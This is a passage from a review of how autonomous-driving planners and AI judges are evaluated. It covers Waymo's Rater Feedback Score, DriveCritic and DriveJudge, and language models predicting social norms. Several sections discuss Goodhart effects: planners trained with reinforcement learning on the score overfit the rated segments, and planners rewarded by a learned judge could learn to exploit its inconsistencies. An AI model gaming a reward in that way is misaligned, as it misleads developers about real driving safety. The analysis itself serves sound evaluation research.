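A single order for all 92 scenarios is a general norm, which people can dispute or apply to a new street. Ordering the rules separately for each scenario, even if it produced a real gain, would only describe 92 sets of preferences and give no guidance for the next scenario. A norm can legitimately depend on context, but someone has to be able to describe that context in advance, as in "hold your course when pedestrians approach the car".

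The pedestrian case may need a better rule rather than a new ranking of the rules. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations that the car causes from those that others cause. A clearance rule that ignored distance lost because a pedestrian walked up to the car would have fixed this scenario, and could apply to others without changing the priorities. But it would require a measure of responsibility, which depends on further assumptions.

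### Deciding which rules apply

Another way to handle context is to leave out rules that do not fit the scene. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 5,730 pairs of paths for *DriveCritic* to show why this might be needed. Each pair compares a human driver's path with an alternative, in a situation where EPDMS, a widely used score, seemed likely to fail. EPDMS multiplies several safety checks by a weighted average of other scores. Its lane-keeping score falls to zero if a car is more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, even if the driver is steering round an obstacle.

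EPDMS matched the human choice in 41% of the 1,166 test pairs, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had picked hard cases, so this result is weak evidence of how EPDMS performs in ordinary traffic. One of them labelled the whole test set alone, and they did not check whether others would agree. Song and colleagues trained a model that interprets images and text to make the same choices, and it reached 76%, slightly below the 78% that always picking the human driver's path would have scored.

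Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, use a similar kind of model only to decide which of seven rules are relevant, and leave the measuring to ordinary code. In simplified form, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

where $s_m$ is how well the car complied with rule $m$, $w_m$ is the rule's usual weight and $g_m$ is its relevance, from 0 to 1. If a stopped truck blocks the lane, the model can set the relevance of lane keeping to 0, so crossing the line costs nothing. Human annotators judged one such crossing of a double yellow line reasonable, but judged another car unreasonable for staying in the opposite lane too long. A model that only switches the rule on or off could struggle to tell those two apart.

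This model has to work on scenes it has not seen, unlike a priority order fitted to each scenario. On 1,083 held-out clips, it scored a randomly chosen reasonable clip above an unreasonable one about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS.

The model also matched 82.8% of the human choices in Song and colleagues' test set, but only after Sun and colleagues removed 304 pairs they considered ambiguous. EPDMS matched 56.5% of the choices in the remaining 862 pairs, or about 487. It matched almost the same number in the full set, so it had probably got nearly all the removed pairs wrong. Much of its apparent conflict with human judgement may therefore have come from pairs in which neither path was clearly better.

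## Waymo's Rater Feedback Score and what happens when planners train on it

Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, released in 2025, evaluates planners, the programs that decide where a self-driving car will go over the next few seconds. It uses experts' marks out of ten for individual paths rather than their choices between two paths. Some developers have since trained planners to maximise the score, and their results show how a score can stop measuring what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target.

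### Why distance from the recorded path is a poor score

The older way to score a planner is to compare its path with the one in the recording. With $p_t$ for the planner's position at moment $t$ and $p^*_t$ for the recorded one, the average displacement error is

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|p_t - p^*_t\|$$

Suppose a mattress is lying in the lane, and the recorded driver passed 1.5 metres to the left of its centre. A planner that passes 1.5 metres to the right of its centre is 3 metres from the recorded path. A planner that drives straight over the centre of the mattress is 1.5 metres from that path, so it scores better.

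*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that displacement errors alone are limited evidence of safe driving that people would endorse. Unlike displacement errors, rule-based scores don't depend on a single recorded path, but calculating them requires the position of every object. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Waymo's score, points out that this is impractical for something like a flock of birds. Rule-based scores also tend to penalise a car heavily for leaving the road, even when that is a reasonable way to avoid an emergency.

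### Rare situations and expert ratings

Xu and colleagues used hand-written rules and Google's Gemini model to search Waymo's recordings for rare events, such as cyclists losing control, animals on the road and people directing traffic around roadworks. In a check on 6.4 million miles of driving, the search selected about 0.1% of the distance. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total.

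The resulting dataset has 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in all. Of these, 2,037 are for training planners, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Waymo published the experts' ratings for the validation segments and held back those for the test segments.

Ratings are especially useful in rare situations, such as driving around a flock of birds. Experts can judge what would be acceptable there, even though one recorded driver doesn't show what people usually do.

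For each segment, labellers found the moment when the car had to make a decision. A prediction model generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, a program narrowed these to about a dozen, and the labellers picked three. At least one had to be good, and the others had to represent different decisions that might be worse.

Each path started with 10 points. Raters took off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficient driving, such as hesitating. They could take off more if a path had several faults. The best path in each segment scored at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

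Under these rules, a path with a single safety fault gets 8 points, and so does a safe path that brakes needlessly and then hesitates. Song and colleagues object that nobody can tell what separates a 7 from an 8 without a published rubric. The rubric is now public, but readers still can't tell from a score of 8 alone whether the path had a safety fault.

The criteria also leave out courtesy, so a car could safely and legally push ahead of someone who has been waiting longer without losing any points.

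Raters could see what other road users did next. This helped them spot collisions, but it gave them hindsight that drivers lack, and the other road users might have reacted differently if the car had taken a different path. Xu and colleagues give no figure for agreement between raters, so it is unclear how much of a two-point difference comes from the path and how much from the rater.

### How the score falls with distance

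The score compares the planner's position with the three rated paths at 3 and 5 seconds, with a tolerance zone around each path. For a car that starts at 11 m/s or more, the zone extends 4 metres forwards and backwards and 1 metre to each side at 3 seconds, and 7.2 metres and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. The zone shrinks at lower starting speeds, to half these distances below 1.4 m/s.

Let $\Delta_{lng}$ and $\Delta_{lat}$ be the planner's distances from rated path $i$ along and across the direction of travel, and let $\tau_{lng}$ and $\tau_{lat}$ be the tolerances. The larger of the two ratios shows how far the planner is from that path:

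$$d_i(t) = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{lng}}{\tau_{lng}}, \frac{\Delta_{lat}}{\tau_{lat}}\right)$$

With $s_i$ for the experts' rating of path $i$, the Rater Feedback Score is

$$\text{RFS} = \max\left(4, \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t \in \{3,5\}} \max_i \; s_i \times 0.1^{\max(d_i(t) - 1, \, 0)}\right)$$

A planner inside a path's zone gets that path's full rating. Outside it, the score falls quickly, reaching a tenth of the rating at twice the tolerance.

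Suppose a car approaches the mattress at 6.2 m/s, a speed at which the tolerances are 75% of full size. The raters gave 10 to steering left around the mattress, 8 to stopping behind it and 6 to driving over it. The planner's path also goes left, but farther out. At 3 seconds, it is 0.6 metres to the side of the top-rated path, within the tolerance of 0.75 metres, so it gets 10. At 5 seconds, it is 1.62 metres to the side, which is 1.2 times the tolerance of 1.35 metres. It therefore gets $10 \times 0.1^{0.2}$, or 6.3. The other two rated paths are too far away to give a higher score, so the final score is the average of 10 and 6.3, or about 8.2.

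The formula takes the highest of the three results, although Song and colleagues describe the score as based on the nearest rated path. A planner that is within tolerance of both a path rated 10 and one rated 5 gets 10, even if it is closer to the path rated 5.

The tolerance also doesn't depend on what lies in each direction. Suppose the top-rated path brakes from 11 m/s and stops 3 metres before the near edge of a pedestrian crossing. A planner that stops 4 metres past that edge is 7 metres off at 5 seconds, so it can still get full marks.

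Planners can get the minimum score of 4 for very different behaviour. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a planner gets a 4 for turning right when all three rated paths turn left. A planner that hit a pedestrian could get the same score, and so could one that took a sensible path nobody had rated.

Xu and colleagues tested the score by improving a planner in ways that should help in rare situations, such as giving it more cameras. The planner's score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. They also found the score was only loosely related to displacement error across 19 planners. These results are encouraging, but a stronger test would be to ask new raters whether they prefer the paths of higher-scoring planners.

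### The human reference of 8.13

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recorded human drivers score 8.13 on the validation segments, a figure it takes from the developers of a planner called Poutine.

Human driving scores below 10 because the experts rated model-generated paths, and the recorded path may lie outside all three tolerance zones. In some segments, even the best-rated path scores below 10. The "human" label is also doubtful, because Xu and colleagues say the recordings mix manual and autonomous driving. If the 8.13 covers all the recorded paths, Waymo's software probably drove some of them. The score measures how closely the recorded driving matches the ratings, not how well people can drive.

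Planners now come close to this figure. On the test segments, Xu and colleagues' simple baseline scored 7.53 and Poutine scored 7.99. A newer planner called VMA scored 8.06.

### Counting added threats

Sun, Zheng and colleagues, who developed VMA, argue in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) that the score is saturated, meaning that strong planners' scores are too close together to distinguish the planners or reveal dangerous mistakes. They propose asking whether a planner's path adds a threat that was absent from the recorded path.

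They used 151 of the validation segments, leaving out those where the future was too uncertain, the recorded car simply kept a constant speed or the camera data had serious errors. People compared the two paths and answered yes, no or not sure. AI agents then sorted the threats into 32 categories based on California's driver handbook, and people reviewed the cases that the agents could not settle. The final score is the share of segments without an added threat:

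$$\text{NATR} = 1 - \frac{\text{segments with at least one added threat}}{\text{all segments}}$$

| Planner | Displacement error over 5 s | Any added threat | Driving-quality problem | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 33% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 28% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 29% | 9% |

Poutine stayed closest to the recorded paths but added the most threats. Even among the paths with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40% added a threat.

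"Threat" is a broad term in these figures. Annotators were told to count an unnecessary manoeuvre as a threat, and the largest group of problems concerned driving quality. Collision risks affected 9% to 17% of paths, which is still high for planners with good scores.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues conclude that there is a large gap between planners and human drivers. However, the recorded driver gets a perfect score by definition, because added threats are judged against that driver's own path. A second person driving through the same scene would take a slightly different path, and annotators might find added threats in it too. Measuring how often they do would give a fair human baseline.

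The project's three annotators agreed well, with an overlap of 79% and a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.71. Two outside annotators were less consistent, as two of the project's annotators had been before they saw more examples. This suggests that people can learn to apply the researchers' idea of a threat, which other road users may not share.

The researchers also claim that their measure identifies difficult scenes more consistently than the Rater Feedback Score does. Poutine added a threat in 73% of the segments where RAP did, while the two planners' worst tenths by Rater Feedback Score overlapped by only 25%. But the threat labels cover about half of all segments, so a lot of overlap would occur by chance. The planners' worst halves by Rater Feedback Score overlap by 70%, so the two measures are about equally consistent when they select similar numbers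 of segments.

The three examples of bad paths with a perfect 10 are more informative. In one, the recorded driver yielded to a cyclist, but the planner and the path that Waymo's raters gave 10 did not. In another, the recorded driver waited at a junction while the planner and the top-rated path both crept into it. The formula worked as intended in both cases, but Sun, Zheng and colleagues disagreed with Waymo's raters about how a driver should behave. The third example shows a fault in the formula, because the planner headed for the edge of the road on a sharp turn but was still within tolerance of a good path.

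### Training on the ratings

Zhou and colleagues first trained their planner, Qwen-Drive-1.0, to imitate recorded driving. They then used reinforcement learning. The planner generated eight paths for each scene, and training made the paths with above-average rewards more likely. On Waymo's 479 validation segments, the reward combined the Rater Feedback Score with a term for staying close to the recorded path. The planner also trained on about 30,000 scenes from two other datasets, with different rewards.

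| | Validation segments, used for the reward | Test segments, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Rater Feedback Score before | 7.95 | 7.78 |
| Rater Feedback Score after | 8.45 | 7.91 |
| Displacement error over 5 s before | 2.31 m | 2.65 m |
| Displacement error over 5 s after | 1.27 m | 2.67 m |

The trained planner scores above the human reference of 8.13, but only on segments whose ratings it had trained on. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the training worked on those scenarios, not that the planner drives better than people. They consider the held-out result more important.

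The score rose by 0.50 on the validation segments but by only 0.13 on the test segments, so about a quarter of the gain carried over. The displacement error almost halved on the validation segments but did not improve on the test segments, which suggests that the planner had learned a lot that was specific to the 479 validation scenes. Its test score of 7.91 is slightly below the 7.99 that Poutine had already reached.

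### How a measure loses meaning as a target

The idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target is known as Goodhart's law. One reason is that every score contains some error:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{error}$$

Choosing the path with the highest score favours good paths, but it also favours paths whose errors happen to be positive. Let $\sigma_Q$ be the spread in quality between the options and $\sigma_E$ the spread in errors. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the share of an above-average score that reflects real quality is, on average,

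$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Suppose the quality of early planners has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the score's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Then, on average, 80% of a planner's measured lead over the mean reflects a real difference in quality. If the planners improve until the standard deviation of their quality is only 0.25 points, the share falls to 20%. Saturation therefore makes a high rank less meaningful, even if nobody is trying to exploit the score.

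Training strengthens this effect because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour the score wrongly rewards. A planner trained on the Rater Feedback Score alone gets the same score at the edge of a tolerance zone as at its centre, even if the edge is next to a cyclist. It also learns any mistakes the raters made. If all eight of its attempts at a scene get the minimum score of 4, it gets no signal that a harmless attempt is better than a crash.

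Zhou and colleagues limit this by adding a reward for staying near the recorded path. Without that reward, the planner scored even higher on the validation segments, at 8.68, but its displacement error was 2.24 metres instead of 1.27. They chose the version with the lower score, though a developer interested only in the leaderboard might have chosen the other.

Xu and colleagues view training on the score more favourably. They note that Poutine, which used it as a reward, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, which used displacement error, scored 7.56. The two planners also differ in other ways, such as their training data. More importantly, the comparison uses the measure Poutine was trained to maximise, so it cannot show how much of the lead came from better driving.

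Zhou and colleagues also tested their planner in AlpaSim, a simulator in which the car's actions affect what it sees next. After reinforcement learning, the planner left the road in 12% of runs, down from 24%, but it made less progress and its rate of close encounters rose from 38% to 41%. These results suggest that training improved some aspects of its driving, although the gains cannot be attributed to Waymo's ratings alone.

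AlpaSim's own score has weaknesses too. One version divides the distance driven by the number of incidents that were the car's fault. The planner DriveWAM did well on it partly because it often stood still or barely moved, so it was rarely at fault. But it had close encounters in 56% of runs, the highest rate of any planner tested.

### Vision-language models as judges

Human ratings cover only a few paths in each scene. To remove this limit, researchers have tried using vision-language models, which take in images and text, to judge any path. The previous section introduced two of these models, DriveCritic and DriveJudge, as ways to decide when a driving rule applies.

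DriveCritic takes as input three camera views, an overhead map with two possible paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and scores for progress and lane keeping. It writes out its reasoning and then picks a path. Song and colleagues trained it first on 1,100 explanations that GPT-5 had written when given the correct answers, and then with rewards for picking the right path. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose from 48% before training to 76%. GPT-5 without special training reached 55%.

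When the researchers swapped the order of the two paths, DriveCritic changed its choice in 18% of pairs. Its accuracy stayed about the same, so overall accuracy alone would not reveal this problem. Its input also covers only a single moment, which can lead to mistakes when, for example, a traffic light is changing.

Sun, Xie and colleagues trained DriveJudge to pick out the rules that matter in a scene, using human judgements of whether 33,577 short clips showed reasonable driving. If people found a clip reasonable but it scored low on a rule, the researchers labelled that rule irrelevant to the scene. This method produces training data efficiently, but it can teach the model to overlook a real fault that people tolerated because the rest of the driving was good.

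Learning what counts as reasonable did little to help DriveJudge choose between two paths. The smaller version of the model matched 56% of human choices before this stage and 59% after it. Reinforcement learning on pairs of paths raised this to 81%, and the larger version reached 83%. DriveCritic scored 76% on the same pairs. Most of DriveJudge's improvement on this test therefore came from training on preference labels, so the source of such labels matters a great deal.

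### Whose preferences the judges learn

The two teams give conflicting accounts of the test labels, which come from Song and colleagues' dataset. Sun, Xie and colleagues say that GPT-4 drafted them and people checked them. Song and colleagues say that their lead author labelled every test pair and that they used GPT-5 only for part of the training set.

If a language model drafted the labels, the checkers may have accepted some doubtful ones, and a judge built on a similar model could score well because it tends to make the same judgments. If one author wrote all the labels, they reflect one person's view of good driving. Either way, they don't represent what road users in general prefer.

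The training labels reflect people's opinions less directly. For 2,626 of the 4,564 training pairs, Song and colleagues assumed that the human driver's path was better. GPT-5 labelled the other 1,938, using instructions based on the author's guidelines. With those instructions, it matched the author's choice in 82% of similar test pairs.

There is also a problem with the 304 pairs that Sun, Xie and colleagues removed from the test as ambiguous, such as those where one car crept forward and the other stayed still. Readers can work out more about these pairs from the published figures.

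A rule that picks the path closest to the human driver's will always pick the human driver's own path. The annotator preferred that path in 912 of the original 1,166 pairs and in 608 of the 862 that remained, so the annotator must have preferred it in all 304 of the removed pairs.

The original test also contained 503 pairs that differed mainly in how much progress the car made. The annotator preferred the human driver's slower path in exactly 304 of these and the faster alternative in the other 199. The filter thus seems to have removed every pair in which the annotator preferred the slower path and kept the rest.

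Some of the removed pairs may well have been ambiguous, but the ambiguity is unlikely to have been all on one side. If so, DriveJudge's 83% does not show whether it can recognise when a driver should hold back, which courtesy often requires. A fairer filter would have asked several people to judge each pair and removed those on which they disagreed, whichever path they preferred.

Both teams suggest using their judges to train planners. A planner rewarded by DriveJudge could learn to drive in ways that lead the judge to ignore lane keeping, and one rewarded by DriveCritic could learn to exploit the judge's inconsistent choices. To check for this, people would have to rate the trained planner's paths, since the existing labels may not cover the new kinds of path it has learned to take.

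## Language models as predictors of what people find appropriate

Judges such as DriveJudge use thousands of human labels to learn what counts as reasonable driving. General-purpose language models are already trained on vast amounts of text about how people behave and how others react. A developer could therefore skip collecting labels and ask one of these models how appropriate people would find an agent's conduct. If its answers were close enough to those of a panel of raters, the model could replace the panel at much lower cost.

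### Ratings of 555 everyday scenarios

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely language models' answers match people's judgements. The researchers paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and kissing, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. In January 2023, 555 people in the US each rated 50 of the 555 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers report about 40 ratings per combination and used the average as the ground truth. These averages are evidence of injunctive norms because they record approval rather than how often people do something.

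Earlier collections of everyday norms include Social Chemistry 101, which contains rules of thumb about social situations, and NormBank, which ties norms to particular settings. Strimling and colleagues object that such research sorts behaviour into categories and checks models against a fixed correct answer. A ten-point scale can show that people find one acceptable behaviour better than another, and keeping each person's ratings also shows how much people differ.

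The researchers asked each language model to estimate, to two decimal places, the average rating that US respondents would give each scenario. They repeated the question five times per scenario and averaged the model's answers. The estimates explained between 82% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 91% (GPT-5) of the variation in the human averages.

The researchers then compared the models with individual participants by mean absolute error. This measures how far a model's estimates, or a participant's ratings, were from the human averages on average.

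| Model | Mean error | Mean error, rounded | People outperformed | People outperformed, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The columns marked "rounded" use estimates rounded to whole numbers. Rounding makes the comparison fairer because participants could only give whole numbers. The paper's abstract gives the unrounded 100% for GPT-4.5 but the rounded percentages for the other three models.

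GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the human averages but a larger mean error than GPT-4.5, so it ordered the scenarios better but placed them less accurately on the scale. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar gap between correlation and accuracy in an older test. Predictions from GPT-4o and an earlier model correlated highly with 940 people's average ratings of 60 situations, yet differed clearly from those averages for 52 of the situations.

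The wide range of scenarios also raises the correlation, because it includes many easy contrasts, such as between fighting in church and talking in a park. A developer usually has to compare closer alternatives, such as a robot waiting behind someone or asking them to move.

### Opinions compared with predictions

The percentages of people outperformed have a more serious problem. The models predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own views. Suppose the average rating for crying on a bus is 4. A participant who knows this but sees nothing wrong with it might rate it 6. That counts as an error of 2, even though she would have predicted the average perfectly.

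Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that people who rate appropriateness are reporting what they think the shared standard is more than their own preference. They cite research showing that people try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgements.

This is partly true, since "How appropriate is it?" prompts people to think about others more than "Do you mind it?" does. But people can knowingly hold a minority view. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked people whether they agreed with various statements and whether most others would. Everyone expected most people to agree that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, including the 11% who did not agree themselves. If the researchers had asked only the first question, that 11% would have seemed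 unaware of the common view.

The spread of the ratings indicates how much this matters. The averages in the US data have a median standard error of 0.32. With 40 ratings per scenario, that implies a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). If the ratings follow a bell curve, their typical distance from the average is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.6 points. A group of people could therefore have a mean error of 1.6, twice that of most of the models, even if they all knew the average. Some of the spread may instead come from people misjudging the norm, but the ratings don't show how much.

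A fair test would give people and models the same task. One group of people would rate the scenarios, and a second group and the models would each predict the first group's average ratings. The people predicting would earn a bonus for accuracy. Economists already pay people to report norms in a similar way. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used the Krupka–Weber method, in which participants earn a bonus (here £0.50) if their rating matches the most common one. This rewards them for reporting what others think, but the others are also trying to guess the most common answer. Asking a separate group for their own opinions would avoid this circularity.

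Nguyen and colleagues asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether they thought most people would. Their score combines how often a respondent agrees with the majority and how often the respondent predicts the majority's view correctly. The best model scored higher than 64.5% of people, but more than two-thirds of the models scored below the human median. These results show that a model's lead over people can be much smaller when both answer the same questions. They do not overturn the findings on everyday norms, because most of the models were old and the statements ranged from facts to proverbs.

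### How large a panel a model could replace

Comparing the model with one person at a time does not answer the developer's question, which is how many raters it could replace. The US data allow a rough estimate. If one person's rating is typically 1.6 points from the average, the mean of $n$ randomly chosen people is typically $1.6/\sqrt{n}$ points from it. A model with error $e$ is then as accurate as a panel of

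$$n = \left(\frac{1.6}{e}\right)^2$$

people. For GPT-4.5, this gives (1.6 / 0.68)², or between five and six people. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are each worth about four, and Claude Sonnet 4 between three and four. This comparison does not require people to predict anything, because a real panel would also be giving its own opinions.

A free substitute for a panel of four to six people is useful, especially where the alternative is a single researcher's judgement, as in DriveCritic's test set. But a developer who needs more accuracy can recruit 25 raters, which would reduce the typical error to about 0.3 points. Asking the same model 25 times would only remove the random variation between its answers.

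Ratings from real people also show how much they disagree, but the models in this study estimated only the average. An average of 4.5 could mean that everyone finds a behaviour slightly awkward, or that half find it fine and half find it outrageous.

### Errors that models share

A developer could build a larger panel from several different models, but this would work only if the models make different mistakes. The table below shows the errors for four of the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong. The last column gives the average of the four models' errors.

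| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 | −0.69 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 | −1.92 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 | +2.38 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 | −2.63 |

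Only GPT-4.5 made a large error in rating waving, so averaging the four models' ratings removes most of that error. All four models rated mumbling at the movies as much less appropriate than people did, so the error of their average is as large as that of a typical model.

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people see mumbling as the considerate way to talk in a cinema, while the models respond to the word's negative associations. For reading in church, they suggest that participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models' ratings reflected someone reading their own book. GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction on that scenario. Both explanations are plausible but untested. The one about church could be tested by changing the wording to "reading a hymn book in church" and seeing whether the gap closes.

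Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), with a mean of 0.49. Perhaps 0.1 of this comes from sampling error in the human averages, which shifts every model's error on a scenario by the same amount. The rest arises because the models tend to misjudge the same scenarios in the same direction.

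If $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)$$

With four independent judges, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance falls to a quarter, so the typical error halves. With a correlation of 0.49, the variance falls only to 62% of its original value and the typical error by about 21%. As $k$ grows, the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, so even an unlimited number of such models would cut the typical error by only 30%.

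The same formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel is equivalent to, $k / (1 + (k-1)\rho)$. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors.

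Choosing models from different companies barely helped, because their errors were almost as strongly correlated as those of models from the same company. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items. The task is not about norms, and many of its items are ambiguous, but the correlation is close to the one in the appropriateness data.

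Combining models can still help in some tasks. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had 15 models forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions. A program that learned how much weight to give each model did better than any single model or simple average. But it needed past questions with known answers, and for norms those answers have to come from people. Kohli found that weighting the judges by their accuracy closed almost none of the gap to an independent panel.

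Adding human raters to a panel of models may improve its accuracy more than adding more models. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), adding models to a group soon stopped improving its accuracy under simple averaging, while groups of people kept getting more accurate as they grew. Mixed groups eventually became more accurate than either.

### Newer models and ninety societies

The 2025 study covered only the US, and its four models have since been superseded. Three of the same researchers, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), tested newer models in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, using ratings by 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 15 behaviours in 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Each model estimated the average rating for every scenario in every society.

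| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, for one scenario | Mean error | People outperformed, average (range across societies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 55% (5–94%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 46% (2–92%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 82% (17–99%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 58% (4–99%) |

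GPT-5 outperformed 99% of people in the US study but only 55% on average here, even though both studies compared the model's predictions with people's own opinions. The two studies used different scenarios and scales, so geography alone does not explain the drop.

The models' estimates differed from human ratings partly because of how the models used the scale. Within a society, their estimates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out as the human averages, and all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did. A developer could correct both faults by collecting some human ratings and rescaling the model's estimates to match. Averaging the models' estimates would not remove the excess strictness, because all four models were too strict.

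Rescaling cannot fix the weak correlations in the second column. These measure how well a model identifies, for each scenario, which societies find the behaviour more acceptable, so a model needs to know how societies differ to do well. It could do well in the first column by giving every society the same answers, because people nearly everywhere prefer some of the same behaviours to others.

The models also underestimated how much societies differ. On average, the spread of their estimates across societies was less than half the spread in the survey.

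Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar. A robot's everyday conduct, such as when it speaks or how long it waits, seems more similar to talking than to kissing or flirting.

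Prompting the models in the language of the local survey helped a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a good test because people there had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the differences between the two countries in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the US. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the US. A developer who leaves the country out of the prompt will therefore probably get the model's idea of American or similar norms.

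The survey is an imperfect standard because the samples were not nationally representative and about 70% of respondents were students. The sampling does not seem to explain the weak correlations, since the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates.

Norms also change, and researchers can survey a panel again to track the changes. Eriksson and colleagues had the models estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the differences with results from two real surveys. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right for 46% to 52% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 65%. Guessing that everything had become more acceptable would have been right for 56%.

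### When the agent is a machine

Predicting what people approve of is a different skill from behaving in ways they approve of. Even for a model used only as a judge, these may be the wrong tests, because the scenarios in both studies describe people and a developer wants to know what people think of a machine.

Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the UK how appropriate it was to split £10 with a stranger in various ways. They told half that a person had chosen the split, and the other half that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants rated the splits as less appropriate overall when the model chose them, although the most common response did not change. In a second experiment, people thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human. An automated judge that has learned only how people rate each other could therefore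 be too lenient towards an AI agent that divides money or, perhaps, one that jumps a queue.

The judge also needs an accurate account of what happened. The scenarios in these studies are short phrases such as "laugh at a job interview", but a robot's conduct is recorded as video and sensor data. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five older models on 30 short stories about norms such as queueing and knocking before entering, and on the same stories as comic strips. The models answered questions about the norms more accurately from the text than from the pictures. GPT-4o did best, but it had also written the stories and drawn the comics, and two of the researchers had set the correct answers.

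A model might give a high rating to the robot that passes within a hand's breadth of a visitor's foot because it failed to detect the visitor's crutches, even if it can predict that people would object to a robot passing so close to someone on crutches. Giving the model a written description by someone who was there would separate errors in perceiving the scene from errors in predicting what people find appropriate, but it would again require a person in the process.

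## Tests of whether AI agents act on unstated norms

A language model can often predict how appropriate people will find a behaviour, but an agent built on that model may not act accordingly. If someone asks whether a guest may walk into a private bedroom, the question points to the norm. An agent sent to find a friend's lost ball has to notice for itself that the ball is in someone's bedroom, recognise that a norm applies, and change its plan.

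*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to score how models behave instead of how they answer questions. Language models played characters with private goals, such as selling a car for a good price, and both human raters and GPT-4 scored the conversations. The scale for social rules ran from −10 to 0, so agents could lose points for breaking norms but not gain any for following them. The raters agreed only moderately (a version of kappa was 0.50). Newer tests mainly use fixed rules to score what the agent did.

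### Familiar norms that the instructions leave out

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. The agent gets a first-person picture of the scene and an ordinary goal, such as collecting a toy from a pickup point. It can get the toy by joining the queue or by pushing in, and the instructions do not mention the queue.

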